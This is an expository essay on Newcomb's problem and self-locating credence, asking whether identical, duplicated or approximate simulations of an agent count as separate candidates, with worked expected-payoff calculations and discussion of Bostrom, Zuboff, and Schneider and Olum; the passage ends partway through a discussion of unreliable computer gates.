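# Whether approximate or duplicated copies of an agent count for more or less when it asks which one it is

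## How a predictor's model of you can change what you should do

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose under uncertainty. The uncertainty is usually about the world, such as whether it will rain, but an agent can also know what the world contains and be unsure which thing in it is itself. Its confidence in each possibility is called its self-locating credence. This matters in practice when someone predicts the agent's choice by running a detailed model of it. The model goes through the same thoughts as the agent, so neither can tell from the inside which one it is, and what the agent should do depends partly on how likely it is to be the model. That likelihood depends on whether two identical runs (a run is one physical execution of a computation) count as two candidates or one, whether a run on bulkier hardware should get more credence, and whether a rough copy counts as a fraction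 of a full one.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard setting for these questions is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and keeps the contents. Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record forecasts the choice and puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it foresees one-boxing. The contents are fixed by the time the agent chooses.

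| | Predictor foresaw one-boxing | Predictor foresaw two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An agent who follows causal decision theory chooses the act with the best expected effects. The choice comes too late to affect the opaque box, and two-boxing pays $1,000 more in each column of the table. So the agent takes both boxes, however good the predictor is.

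Evidential decision theory, the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news if you learned you had done it, normally leads to the opposite choice. If the predictor is right with probability R whichever way the agent chooses, a one-boxer expects $1,000,000 × R and a two-boxer expects $1,000,000 × (1 − R) plus $1,000. One-boxing is therefore better news even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, as long as R exceeds 0.5005.

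An agent can also compare policies before the problem begins. A policy sets the probability of each act, and these probabilities are the same wherever the agent finds itself in the problem. In a November 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson considered an agent that one-boxes with probability p and a predictor that fills the opaque box with the same probability. The expected payoff is $1,000,000p + $1,000(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1. One-boxing is therefore the best advance policy, meaning the policy with the highest expected payoff judged beforehand, given how predictions vary with policy. An agent that follows causal decision theory usually gets $1,000. Nozick reported that people split almost evenly over the problem, and that many were convinced the other half was being silly.

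### The simulation argument for one-boxing

Neither side of that dispute usually asks how the predictor foresees the agent's choice. Aaronson did, and he argued that an agent could base its choice on anything, such as whether a phrase from a childhood memory has an odd number of letters. A reliable predictor must therefore be able to predict everything the choice could depend on. Aaronson called this task "you-complete", after the computer science term for a problem whose solution would solve every other problem in its class. He concluded that the predictor must be running a copy of the agent. In that case, the agent at the boxes cannot know whether it is the original, who will receive the money, or the predictor's copy.

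The statistician Radford Neal independently reached the same conclusion in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). By his account, he had written up the idea about twenty years earlier, but the journal *Mind* rejected the paper. His argument relies on functionalism, the view that anything with the right functional organisation has a mind, whatever it is made of. Neal argues that to predict a difficult choice with near-perfect accuracy, the predictor must measure the agent's brain and simulate its thinking. On a functionalist view, that simulation is a second conscious being. If the agent is the simulation, its choice causes the predictor to fill the opaque box or leave it empty. One-boxing may therefore win the original person $1,000,000, and at worst it costs that person $1,000.

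None of this requires backward causation. In the sequence described in the forum post *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, the predictor scans the original and places the model in a mock version of the problem. The model chooses, and the predictor fills the real opaque box accordingly before the original arrives and chooses. Only the model's choice affects what is in the box. Neither knows which position it occupies, so each has to use ordinary causal reasoning to weigh both possibilities. Nozick had supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into both boxes and would certainly advise taking both. Neal replies that the friend may not be there, if the predictor is simulating the agent and not the friend. A friend who is there and understands the situation will advise taking only one.

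The argument depends on the predictor's method. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes a predictor who sorts people into categories by traits such as church membership or library loans, and predicts from how others in the same category chose. Such a predictor could be right perhaps 80% of the time, and it runs nothing that could be the agent, so Neal takes both boxes. He thinks the predictor would need to model the agent's thoughts only to reach accuracies like 99.99%. A commenter on Aaronson's blog had earlier raised the related doubt that the predictor only has to forecast one act, not a whole mind. Aaronson answered that the agent could let the act depend on any part of its mind. That answer works for an agent who really does choose that way, but most people would not, and a cruder process might predict them well.

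Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, instead consider extending the argument to predictors that do not literally simulate anyone. Perhaps an agent should still think it might be the prediction, because anything that acts exactly as the agent does should be treated as an exact copy. Here, "model" therefore means any process, detailed or rough, that a predictor runs to work out what the agent will choose. This raises the question of how much a rough process should count.

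### What the model wants

The argument also assumes that the model cares about the original's payoff. The model collects nothing, and the predictor will presumably switch it off once the model has chosen. Neal (2006) supposed that the model sympathises with the original, or that the agent meant to give the money to charity all along, in which case it hardly matters who collects. Aaronson told a commenter that even a simulated agent is assumed to aim at its real-world counterpart's earnings, and later, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), described the two as "tethered together" with common interests. *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* concedes that the whole argument may fail because of this assumption.

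Neal's 2026 paper gives the fullest defence. He grants that an agent that cares only about itself should choose as if it were the original, because if it is the model, nothing it does affects its fate. Causal decision theory then again recommends taking both boxes. But he finds such indifference bizarre in a being whose thoughts nearly match the original's and who can never be sure it isn't the original. He also doubts that the indifference is coherent, because a person changes from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about "me" in the strictest sense would have no reason to care about his own future.

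The last step is less secure than the rest. An egoist can care about the later person who will remember being him without caring about someone elsewhere who thinks like him, and the original will never remember having been the model. Readers who agree with the egoist can keep the argument by using Neal's charity version, in which the agent's goal doesn't refer to the agent.

### Halving and thirding

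How likely is the agent to be the model? Philosophers have debated questions of this kind mainly through the Sleeping Beauty problem. *Sleeping Kelly* (Abramowitz, 2025) quotes Adam Elga's wording of it from 2000. Researchers put Beauty to sleep for two days and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. When she wakes, how confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

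Halving keeps the prior probability of each possible world and divides it among the candidates inside that world. Beauty knew in advance that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing about the coin when she wakes. Heads stays at 1/2, and the two tails wakings get 1/4 each.

Thirding, also called the self-indication assumption, divides credence among candidates in proportion to their expected number across all possible worlds. The heads waking, the first tails waking and the second tails waking each have an expected number of 1/2, so each gets a credence of 1/3. If the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of all wakings would follow heads.

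Each rule has an awkward consequence, and Aaronson's 2013 essay shows both with a puzzle adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An experimenter tosses a fair coin while the agent lies unconscious in a white room. On heads, she makes a thousand copies and wakes them in a thousand identical white rooms; on tails, she wakes the agent alone. On waking, a halver gives even odds and a thirder gives 1,000 to 1 in favour of heads, which strikes many people as absurd. In a second version, she paints 999 of the thousand rooms blue, and the agent wakes in a white one. The thirder now gives even odds, but the halver had only one chance in a thousand of seeing white walls after heads, so must give 1,000 to 1 in favour of tails. No one can consistently give even odds in both versions.

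Betting arguments favour thirding but don't settle the matter. Many of them use a diachronic Dutch book, a series of bets made at different times that together guarantee a loss, even though the agent accepts each one at odds that match its credences. Abramowitz finds that under a betting strategy that is optimal in the long run, thirders avoid such books but halvers do not. According to *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), some philosophers hold that halvers can avoid them too, particularly by following evidential decision theory. The article also attributes some strange results in these games to the difficulty of coordinating with one's past and future selves, not to faulty credences.

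The halving and thirding rules agree when a predictor is certain to run one full model of one original. Every possible world then contains the same two candidates, so both rules give the agent a credence of 1/2 in being the model. The rules disagree when the agent is unsure whether a model exists. If the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to run one, halving gives 1/4 and thirding gives 1/3, as Cooper and colleagues calculate in their treatment of a predictor who is right 75% of the time. Both rules start from a list of candidates, but neither determines who belongs on it, and a separate counting rule has to determine whether everyone on the list counts equally.

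### Weight, influence and the threshold

The agent's credence that it is the model depends on how much the model counts relative to the original. If the original has a weight of 1 and the model has a weight of w, the agent's credence in being the model is w/(1 + w), and its credence in being the original is 1/(1 + w).

The other quantity is influence, d, which is how much the model's choice changes the probability that the predictor fills the opaque box. If the predictor always follows the model's choice, d = 1. Neal imagines an assistant who sometimes fills the boxes wrongly after an accurate simulation. If the assistant makes this mistake one time in ten, the probability that the opaque box is full is 0.9 when the model one-boxes and 0.1 when it two-boxes, so d = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

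Write M for the opaque prize and k for the sure sum in the transparent box. If the agent is the model, one-boxing instead of two-boxing raises the original's expected payoff by d × M. If the agent is the original, one-boxing costs k. Weighting each effect by its credence, the expected gain from one-boxing is

w/(1 + w) × d × M − 1/(1 + w) × k = (w × d × M − k)/(1 + w).

With w = d = 1 and the usual sums, the gain from one-boxing is ($1,000,000 − $1,000)/2 = $499,500. Neal reaches this figure, as do Cooper and colleagues. Neal points out that the gain does not depend on whether the model and the original actually make the same choice. It is half of the $999,000 difference between both one-boxing and both two-boxing, because under causal decision theory each counts only the effect of its own choice.

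Since 1 + w is always positive, the gain is positive when w × d × M exceeds k. The agent should therefore take one box if w × d is greater than k/M and both boxes if it is smaller. At the usual stakes k/M is 0.001, so with d = 1 the agent should take both boxes only if the model's weight is below one thousandth of the original's. The table gives the expected gain from one-boxing with d = 1 and M = $1,000,000, for the usual sure sum and for a much larger one.

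| Weight of the model (w) | Gain if k = $1,000 | Gain if k = $900,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $499,500 | $50,000 |
| 0.5 | $332,667 | −$266,667 |
| 0.01 | $8,911 | −$881,188 |
| 0.001 | $0 | −$898,102 |
| 0.000001 | −$999 | −$899,998 |

In the middle column, an agent should take one box whether a model counts fully, by half or by a hundredth, so it doesn't need to settle which weight is right. The exact weight matters in two situations. The first is when the sure sum is close to the opaque prize, as in the right-hand column, where the threshold is 0.9 and a modest discount on the model reverses the decision. The second is when a counting rule produces tiny weights, as it could if it scaled credence by some physical quantity that is vastly different in a brain and a computer.

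By the same arithmetic, one-boxing remains the better choice unless the model is almost indifferent to the original's money. Suppose the model values a dollar in the original's pocket at only a fraction c of what the original does. Then c multiplies M, and with w = d = 1 and the usual sums, any c above 0.001 still favours one box. Neal also sets aside the possibility that there is no original and no money, though he says this would be a major worry in reality. If that possibility is equally likely whichever act the agent chooses, it doesn't affect which act is better, because neither would then pay anything.

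### Four tests for a stable credence

An agent facing the boxes can use a counting rule only if the rule gives it a credence steady enough to act on. Four questions show how that credence might not be steady enough.

The test of redundancy is whether the credence changes when the predictor's machine does the same work twice. In a footnote to his 2026 paper, Neal asks whether an artificial agent and its duplicate, running on two computers in identical surroundings, are two conscious beings or one. Anyone who answers "two" has to say how many there are on a single computer that performs every operation twice to correct hardware errors. If there are also two in that case, w rises from 1 to 2 and the agent's credence in being the model rises from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the duplication has no bearing on what the predictor will conclude.

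The test of small changes is whether a tiny physical difference moves the credence a lot. Neal's footnote also raises a difficulty of this kind for those who count identical runs as one. Suppose the duplicate runs in surroundings where a few colours differ by a barely perceptible amount, which creates a tiny chance that it behaves differently. If there are now two beings, this small change has added a whole candidate. Neal wonders whether it matters if there are one or two. At the usual stakes it does not, because weights of 1 and 2 lie on the same side of the threshold. But with a sure sum of $900,000, a change that moved w from 1 to 0.5 would make one-boxing the worse act instead of the better one.

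The third test, ignorance, is whether the credence depends on facts the agent cannot know. An agent may know the predictor's record and the sums at stake but nothing about how the predictor works. Cooper and colleagues note that if some number of simulations can account for a predictor's behaviour, one more can account for it equally well, provided the predictor ignores the extra one. Suppose the predictor runs two full models, each of weight 1, and consults only one. Their total weight is 2, but a model that does not know whether the predictor will consult it has an average influence of 1/2. The product w × d is still 1, and the gain from one-boxing is $999,000/3, or $333,000. The agent should one-box with or without the idle model, but its credence in being a model rises from 1/2 to 2/3 because of something it could never observe, so the credence fails the test even though the act it supports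 stays the same.

The remaining test is whether a policy is self-consistent, or "ratifiable" in the literature, meaning that it still looks best to an agent who expects to follow it. Cooper and colleagues require every act that the policy might select to have the highest expected causal payoff, given the beliefs of someone who is following that policy. One-boxing passes easily when there is a single model with fixed w and d, because the gain of d × M and the loss of k are the same whatever the other party does. It can fail when w or d depends on what the agent expects to do. For example, a rule might give the model a weight of 0.0005 if the agent expects to one-box and 1 if it expects to two-box, with d = 1 throughout. An agent who expects to one-box then calculates that one-boxing loses about $500, so it switches to two-boxing. It now calculates that one-boxing gains $499,500, so it switches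 back. Influence can shift in the same way, as in Neal's analysis of a predictor who follows the majority of three models, where any one model makes a difference only if the other two disagree.

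## Whether identical runs count once or separately

Two runs are identical when they carry out the same computation, step by step, on the same inputs. If the computation supports conscious thought, both runs support the same thoughts, and nothing in either run reveals which one it is. A predictor could easily produce such runs by starting the model on two machines for safety, or by using one machine that performs every operation twice. The agent then needs to know whether the two runs are two things it might be or one thing that exists in two places.

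For a human agent, the question concerns only the predictor's models, because none of them will match the original exactly. Neal points out that quantum physics rules out duplicating a physical state in full without disturbing it, so a simulated person would at best think very nearly the same thoughts as the original. Computers, however, are designed so that their states can be copied exactly. A predictor could run a duplicate of a digital agent in the same artificial surroundings on a faster machine and have a perfect prediction before the original began to deliberate. The model and the original would then be identical runs, and Neal asks whether they would be one conscious being or two. He also leaves open whether such an agent should choose as a human should.

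### The case for counting once

The philosopher Arnold Zuboff came to this view through a thought experiment he thought of as a schoolboy in 1961. In *One Self* (Zuboff 1990), he describes a scientist who has put your brain at one end of an operating table and a perfect duplicate at the other. Electrodes give both brains the stimulation that yours would have received in your head. Most people would say there are two subjects with two exactly similar experiences, just as there can be two ashtrays of the same design on a coffee table.

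The scientist now swaps a quarter of your brain for the matching quarter of the duplicate's, so fast that the brain activity shows no trace of it. You surely haven't moved to the other end of the table along with a quarter of your brain. The second swap starts from the same position as the first, so it shouldn't move you either, nor should the third or the fourth. But after four swaps, all the matter in the two brains has changed places. The scientist could have reached the same arrangement by exchanging the brains whole, and then everyone would say that you had moved.

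The two procedures differ only in their history, and Zuboff found it implausible that history alone could determine which end of the table you are at. He concluded that there had been one subject and one experience from the beginning, present in both brains. He compared an experience to a novel. A shop with two copies of *Huckleberry Finn* has two books but one novel and one Huck. Exchanging the first halves of the books changes the books but not the novel, and the novel remains in the shop as long as one copy does.

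Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, replies that at every stage of the procedure, two lumps of brain matter each support a stream of experience. We can say that the brains changed places, or that they stayed put and exchanged all their matter, but there are two streams either way. Similarly, if two identical ships gradually exchanged all their planks, nobody would conclude that there had only ever been one ship. Zuboff's article contains an answer to this comparison, which is that a subject, unlike a brain, can't be half here and half there, so there must always be a definite answer to where you are. Anyone who thinks the answer can be indeterminate, as it can be for ships, has no need to reduce two subjects to one.

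Zuboff also argues from the improbability of his own existence. On the ordinary view, a person exists only if particular matter takes on a particular form, and almost none of these combinations ever occur. If any matter with the right form would have been you, your existence was much less improbable. He imagines that your mother wakes you to fetch *Huckleberry Finn* because one of two aunts has phoned the bookshop and found that it has a copy. Bella would have asked whether the novel was anywhere in the shop, while Tilly would have asked only about the copy nearest the phone. Since you are awake, Bella probably called. Like thirding, this inference favours hypotheses on which you were more likely to exist, so a halver has reason to resist it. Zuboff follows it to the conclusion that all conscious beings are one person, which goes much further than counting identical runs once. An agent who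 accepted that conclusion could not ask which candidate it was, even if the candidates were very different.

A simpler argument for counting identical runs once is that it would be strange if an engineer's precaution against hardware faults affected anyone's beliefs about who they are. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (Schneider and Olum, 2013) considers a computer that does everything twice, like the one in Neal's footnote, and notes that Tandem Computers has built such machines. If duplicates count separately, a person simulated on one of them is two observers.

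Schneider and Olum describe this as a window into the computer's design "which probably should not exist". For example, suppose an agent initially thinks a predictor's machine is equally likely to run a model of her once or twice. Including the original, there are two candidates for who she is in the first case and three in the second. A thirder who counts runs separately multiplies each case's probability by its number of candidates, which gives 2 × 1/2 = 1 and 3 × 1/2 = 1.5. Her credence that the machine runs the model twice is then 1.5/2.5, or 3/5, even though she hasn't inspected the machine. A halver keeps that credence at 1/2, but her credence that she is a model is 7/12, whereas it would be 1/2 if she were sure of a single run.

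An intuition about survival also favors counting identical runs once. In the forum post *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai supposes that all of humanity lives in a simulation with 100 identical copies, which run in step without communicating. The operators are running out of money and can either keep one copy and shut down the other 99, or take a gamble with a 1% chance of saving all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. On average one copy survives either way, so anyone who values every copy equally should be indifferent. Dai prefers to keep one copy for certain and guesses that most people would agree.

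One commenter attributes the preference to ordinary risk aversion. Another doubts that intuitions from a world without copying are any guide here, and adds that indifference would look more reasonable if someone else were certain to keep another 50 copies running. Counting identical runs once explains that shift well, because the same lives would then continue whatever the operators did. But the case is about value, and in the discussion Dai raises the possibility that two identical streams of experience both exist but are not worth twice as much as one. Someone who believes that can share the preference and still count runs separately.

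### The case for counting separately

Bostrom's first argument is ethical. Suppose someone plans to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If the copy would add no experience, it would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to object to making it. Bostrom finds it far-fetched that torturing a person could become less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists somewhere else.

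The argument is stronger if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thought likely on the cosmological data of the time. Random physical processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. If identical experiences counted once, nobody could cause a pain or a pleasure, because each one would already exist, and an ethics concerned with the experiences we cause could not guide our choices. Bostrom thinks it much more plausible that we can affect what experiences there are, which requires duplicates to add to the total.

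This argument relies on the reader's moral judgements, and Dai's case shows that those judgements don't all support the same conclusion. Many people who would object to a second copy in agony may see little value in a hundredth copy of a contented life. Someone could also condemn torture for what it does to its victim, without asking whether it increases the number of experiences in the universe.

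Bostrom's second argument concerns evidence, and it is harder to avoid. Cosmologists measure the temperature of the background radiation left over from the early universe at about 2.7 K. In a universe large enough to contain every possible human experience, some observers will see a reading of 3.1 K even if the true temperature is 2.7 K, because their instruments fail or they are hallucinating. But nearly everyone who takes the measurement sees the true value. A reading of 2.7 K therefore supports a true temperature of 2.7 K over 3.1 K, because that reading would be common in the first case and rare in the second.

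If identical experiences count once, this difference disappears. Whichever temperature is correct, each fully specific experience of reading 2.7 K or 3.1 K exists exactly once. Bostrom considers the possibility that there are more ways to experience one reading than the other, but answers that this imbalance would be the same on both hypotheses, so it couldn't be evidence for either.

Schneider and Olum rely on similar reasoning in a finite multiverse. Physicists report that they have found the Higgs boson, and their data had less than a one in a million chance of occurring without it. If many millions of copies of these physicists ran the same experiment in universes with no Higgs boson, about one in a million of them would still get misleading data. The real physicists can be confident only if they may treat themselves as typical, which makes it very unlikely that they are among the misled.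 Counting each distinct experience once would give far too much credence to being one of the misled copies.

Someone who counts identical experiences once cannot recover the evidence with a plain count, but could try to recover it by weighting experiences unequally, for example by the length of the shortest description that locates each one. Bostrom's argument also falls short of establishing separate counting, because it supports only the weaker claim that frequencies across a large universe must matter. It doesn't follow that two circuits doing the same work inside one fault-tolerant machine must count as two observers.

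Bostrom adds that counting identical runs once would make your experiences depend on distant events. Your brain might start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that exists nowhere else, and stop at 10:34, when it enters a state that some brain in another galaxy has already been in. This objection is weaker, because it assumes that one brain produces the experience and the others add nothing. Zuboff holds that a single experience is equally present in every brain that has the pattern, so on his view your brain would still have experience at 10:34.

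### The horse race

Schneider and Olum test the view that identical simulations count as one observer by asking what happens when the simulations diverge. Suppose 100 simulations count as one observer and a few of the computers malfunction. If the simulated lives on those computers become quite different, it is natural to say that there are now several observers. But if the simulations track individual atoms, one could differ from the others by a single atom, which seems a poor reason to count a new observer. Any cutoff between a one-atom difference and a quite different life looks arbitrary.

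In their main example, ten groups of simulations have each bet on a different horse in a ten-horse race. Each group contains 100 identical simulations. If identical simulations count once, there are ten observers, and each has a credence of 1/10 that she will win. After the race, the program makes a tiny change to each of the 100 simulations that backed the winner. The change never enters their consciousness, but they are no longer identical, so there are now 100 winners and nine losers. Each of the 109 observers should have a credence of 100/109, or about 92%, that she has won, perhaps before anyone has posted the result.

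One possible fix is to count simulations separately from the start if they will ever differ. Schneider and Olum consider this worse. There would then be 109 observers before the race, and each, whichever horse she had backed, should be 92% confident of winning as soon as she placed her bet. The program's later behaviour would affect what she should believe now.

A follower of Zuboff could reply that a change outside consciousness doesn't alter the experience, so there are still ten observers after the race. That answers the example as it stands, but the program could instead give each winner's surroundings a slightly different shade of blue, with the difference only just perceptible to her, like the colour difference in Neal's footnote. There would then be 109 distinct experiences, and the credence of having won would rise as well.

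Another way out is to divide a group's credence whenever the group splits. The 100 winners would share a credence of 1/10 among them, and each observer's credence in having won would remain 1/10. But credence would then depend on the past. A hundred slightly different simulations that began separately would get 100 shares, while a hundred indistinguishable simulations that began as one would get a single share between them. Zuboff's case for counting once began with the thought that a difference in history alone could not matter so much, so he could hardly accept this rule.

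### Copying machines, tapes and numbers

Schneider and Olum conclude from the horse race that duplicates should count separately in all circumstances, despite the doubled computer. Under that rule, if someone copies your brain state into 100 simulations while you sleep, you should give odds of 100 to 1 in favor of waking as a simulation. They then look for a way to limit what counts as a duplicate.

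An ordinary brain simulation stores the brain's current state in memory and repeatedly calculates the next state from that one and incoming sensory information. Schneider and Olum imagine a second computer that goes through exactly the same states by copying each one from the first, without calculating anything. Suppose you know that you are a simulation running on computers A and B, which are about to give you different experiences. With no other machines involved, you should give even odds to each experience. If 99 copying machines are attached to A and none to B, should you give odds of 100 to 1 that you will have A's experience?

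Schneider and Olum doubt that a copying machine can be said not to think just because none of its states causes the next. Suppose the second computer copies a state, then calculates the same state from the previous one and stores the result over the copy. Storing the result only replaces data with identical data. If that makes the machine an observer, it is hard to see why calculating the result and discarding it would not. They also reverse the order, so that the machine calculates each state and then overwrites it with an identical copy. It seems odd for an observer's existence to depend on which of two identical entries came last.

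If a copying machine counts as a run, it should still count when it reads the first computer's states later from magnetic tape. It never uses its own memory for anything, so it shouldn't matter if that memory is broken and stores nothing, and then perhaps the tape alone is enough. Tape drives often compress data, and since one fixed rule generates every state from the one before, a very efficient drive could record only the step numbers, 1, 2, 3 and so on. With a suitable decompression rule, any data can stand for any other data. The states are also just large numbers, which arguably exist whether or not a computer writes them down. But a sequence of numbers can't exist twice. If every possible future is a sequence that exists exactly once, all futures are equally likely, and ordinary probability makes no sense.

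Bostrom's account of when one computer becomes two gives a better test for separate runs than the order of copying and calculating. He holds that two computations are separate only if each would proceed independently when given different inputs. A machine that copies its states from another computer fails this condition, because it would keep copying them whatever other input it received. A computer that duplicates each basic operation and merges the results before the next also fails, and Bostrom counts only one experience in that case. His condition therefore excludes the tapes and some forms of redundant hardware as separate runs. It doesn't exclude two complete runs on separate machines, which he counts as two, and intermediate cases lead him to fractional numbers of experiences.

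Schneider and Olum find no such stopping point. They call it ridiculous to include tapes and numbers, and consider giving up this kind of reasoning. But if copies of you will live through every possible future, it is hard to say what the probability of rain tomorrow would mean without some way of counting them. They are most troubled by the influence this gives to questions about personal identity. Whether two copies are one person or two has traditionally had no practical effect, but the answer now helps determine which theories of physics they should believe. Schneider and Olum say they have no adequate solution.

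*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a framework for classifying objections to digital consciousness, includes the objection that separating one computer into two would produce two identical conscious experiences, which some people find counterintuitive. An agent that concluded that no computer is conscious could be sure it was not a model running on one, so the question of how to count runs would not arise for it.

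### Applying the tests to a predictor

Suppose the original is human and the predictor's models differ from it very slightly, so the original is always a separate candidate. The table shows the agent's credence that it is a model when each distinct candidate has a weight of 1.

| What the predictor runs | Identical runs count once | Runs count separately |
|---|---|---|
| One model | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two identical models | 1/2 | 2/3 |
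| 100 identical models | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| 100 models, each with a barely different shade on the wall | 100/101 | 100/101 |

Counting identical runs separately fails the test of redundancy, because the credence in the right-hand column rises as the predictor repeats work it has already done. Counting them once passes that test but fails the test of small changes, because a slight difference in colour moves the credence from 1/2 to 100/101. Both rules also fail the test of ignorance in these examples, because the agent can't find out how many runs there are or whether the walls match.

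Counting identical runs separately also requires deciding which physical events make up one run. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that the clusters of chips behind today's language models interweave the calculations for many conversations. If each conversation would be conscious when run alone, the cluster might contain many minds or at most one. Shiller considers both positions coherent and doesn't see how to decide between them. Schneider and Olum raise a similar difficulty at a smaller scale, because every electronic operation moves many electrons, and in that sense every computer is highly redundant. Brains are more redundant still. If all this redundancy counted, the original could count for many times more than a model, and at the usual stakes a factor of more than 1,000 would make two-boxing the better choice.

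If the predictor reads the result of just one run, the choice of boxes doesn't depend on whether identical runs count once or separately. As with the predictor that ignores one of its two models, the extra weight and the lower influence cancel out, so w × d stays at 1. Even with 100 identical models and a sure sum of $900,000, one-boxing is still better by $50,000 if the models count once and by about $990 if they count separately.

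The same is true of a digital agent whose model is an exact duplicate. If the two runs count separately, one-boxing gains the usual $499,500. If they count once, a single subject is present in both places and can no longer ask which of the two it is. Its choice both fills the opaque box and gives up the $1,000, so one-boxing gains the full $999,000. A barely perceptible difference in colour between the runs would make them two subjects and halve the gain, but one-boxing would still be the better choice.

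The count changes the decision if the predictor runs three identical models and follows the majority. Under causal decision theory, an agent that counts the runs separately treats the choices of the other two as fixed. Those two always agree, so the third can never change the majority. Each model's influence is therefore 0, and one-boxing loses $250 on average, which is the guaranteed $1,000 multiplied by the 1/4 credence in being the original. An agent that counts the runs once treats them as a single model with an influence of 1, so one-boxing gains $499,500 on average. If a predictor added two runs only to guard against hardware faults, an agent that counts runs separately would switch from one-boxing to two-boxing.

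The first agent could try to avoid this by counting the three runs as one choice while still giving them three shares of credence. Then w = 3 and d = 1, and the agent would take one box whenever the sure sum was less than three times the opaque prize. For example, it would turn down a certain $2,000,000 to get $1,000,000.

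## Fractions of a mind in unreliable or partly separated computers

Bostrom's condition for separate runs gives clear answers for two complete computers and for one computer that merely duplicates each basic operation. To examine the cases in between, he imagines turning one computer into two in small steps. He assumes for this argument that a powerful enough computer running the right program would be conscious.

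### Splitting a computer lengthwise

Bostrom imagines a computer made of copper wires that simulates a mind and the world it lives in. Someone slides a thin sheet of insulation lengthwise into a wire, along a plane that no current crosses. They then cut through the insulation, move the two halves of the wire far apart, and adjust the power supply so that each half has the same current and voltage as the whole wire had. The same steps split the memory registers and the logic gates, which turn incoming signals into outgoing ones by a simple rule. The result is two computers, each running the original program.

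If runs count separately, there is one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. Inserting the insulation must have added the second stream, even though it doesn't change the path of any current. The imaginary plane can't have added it because it changes nothing physical, and moving the halves apart can't have because they already work independently by then.

The insulation changes what would happen under different conditions. Before it was added, if something had blocked the upper half of the wire, the current would have flowed around the obstacle through the lower half. Afterwards, each half would respond only to its own inputs. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends on something like these counterfactual connections. On this view, a thick wire produces no more experience than a thin one, even though it contains enough copper for two thin wires.

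Tomasik, in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, an essay on which minds deserve moral concern, agrees that doubling the thickness of a brain's wires shouldn't matter, because the brain couldn't tell. He reports that many people use similar reasoning against Bostrom, arguing that the brain wouldn't notice the insulation going in, so its experience couldn't have doubled. But neither half would notice anything on Bostrom's view either, since each would go on having the same thoughts. Tomasik points out that no law requires the amount of consciousness to stay constant, and that asking what "you" would notice already assumes there is one of you.

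However, counterfactuals may not be quite the right test. Pruss (2004), in *Functionalism and the Number of Minds*, describes an observer who watches two duplicate minds and would blow up both if any part of one fell out of step with its counterpart. The minds stay in step, so he never acts. But while he is watching, neither mind would carry on independently if its inputs changed. Under a strict counterfactual test, his presence alone would therefore reduce two experiences to one.

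Bostrom mentions an alternative by the philosopher Colin Klein that avoids this result. Klein explains computation by dispositions, which are properties like fragility that a thing has even when nothing triggers them. On his account, a system carries out a computation if its parts have the right dispositions and the run activates them. Duplication still happens only once the insulation is in place, because only then does each half have its own dispositions to conduct, store or block signals, and an observer with explosives doesn't remove them.

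Pruss uses the duplicate minds to attack functionalism. He treats each part of one mind and its counterpart in the other as a single larger part, which counts as broken if the two ever differ. The combined system has the same organisation and history as either mind alone, so a functionalist should apparently count three minds. If being inside a larger mind disqualifies the two smaller ones, there is only one. Pruss finds both answers absurd. Bostrom's condition might keep the count at two, because the combined system could not carry on with inputs that its halves did not share, and so is not separate from them. But a functionalist who thinks organisation alone makes a mind would have to add independence to the theory to use this reply.

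### Duplicating part of an experience

There are two ways to add the insulation gradually, and Bostrom treats them differently. One is to insulate a few components completely and then extend the insulated stretch. Insulating only one or two gates does not duplicate any experience, because so few gates perform far too little computation to support one.

Eventually the duplicated stretch includes a large part of the computer and stays in place for a significant time. If the added circuit would have produced some experience running by itself, that experience now exists twice. Longer stretches duplicate larger pieces of experience until there are two full streams. Bostrom finds this fairly unproblematic because it needs no new criterion for consciousness and each duplicated piece is duplicated completely.

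For an agent deciding which box to take, it matters which part of the model is duplicated. Suppose a predictor's machine splits for one minute while the model is wondering which candidate it is, then merges again. During that minute there are two models and one original, so an agent that weights them equally has a credence of 2/3 in being a model. Before and after the split, the credence is 1/2. Duplicating only the model's view of the wall would not obviously add a candidate, because visual experience alone doesn't include any reasoning about which box to take.

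### Leaky insulation and unreliable gates

The other way is to insulate the whole computer at once, starting with a sheet too thin to stop any current and slowly thickening it. Bostrom models an imperfect sheet as a set of random devices, one on each component, that let a signal through with probability P. There is one computer at P = 1 and two at P = 0. If each device is randomly set at the start to block or pass every signal, some stretches are insulated and others are not, so the earlier reasoning about stretches still applies.

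It is difficult to count the experiences when the devices keep choosing at random. With a high P, signals cross all the time and the halves do not work independently. By an enormous coincidence, though, every device might block every signal throughout one run. The halves would then have behaved exactly like two separate computers, which raises the question of whether they produced two experiences.

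Bostrom considers the view that a lucky sequence of events only imitates a computation, because carrying one out requires reliability. *Computational Implementation* (2016) independently defends the requirement that a physical system reliably move between states as a computational model's instructions specify. But reliability comes in degrees. Bostrom reasons that if duplication depends on reliability, duplication must come in degrees too, so there might be a fractional number of identical experiences, such as 1.78.

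The same problem arises with a single computer, so people who count identical runs as one can't avoid it. A computer with unreliable gates could happen to go through exactly the same states as a reliable one. Bostrom distinguishes three ways this could happen.

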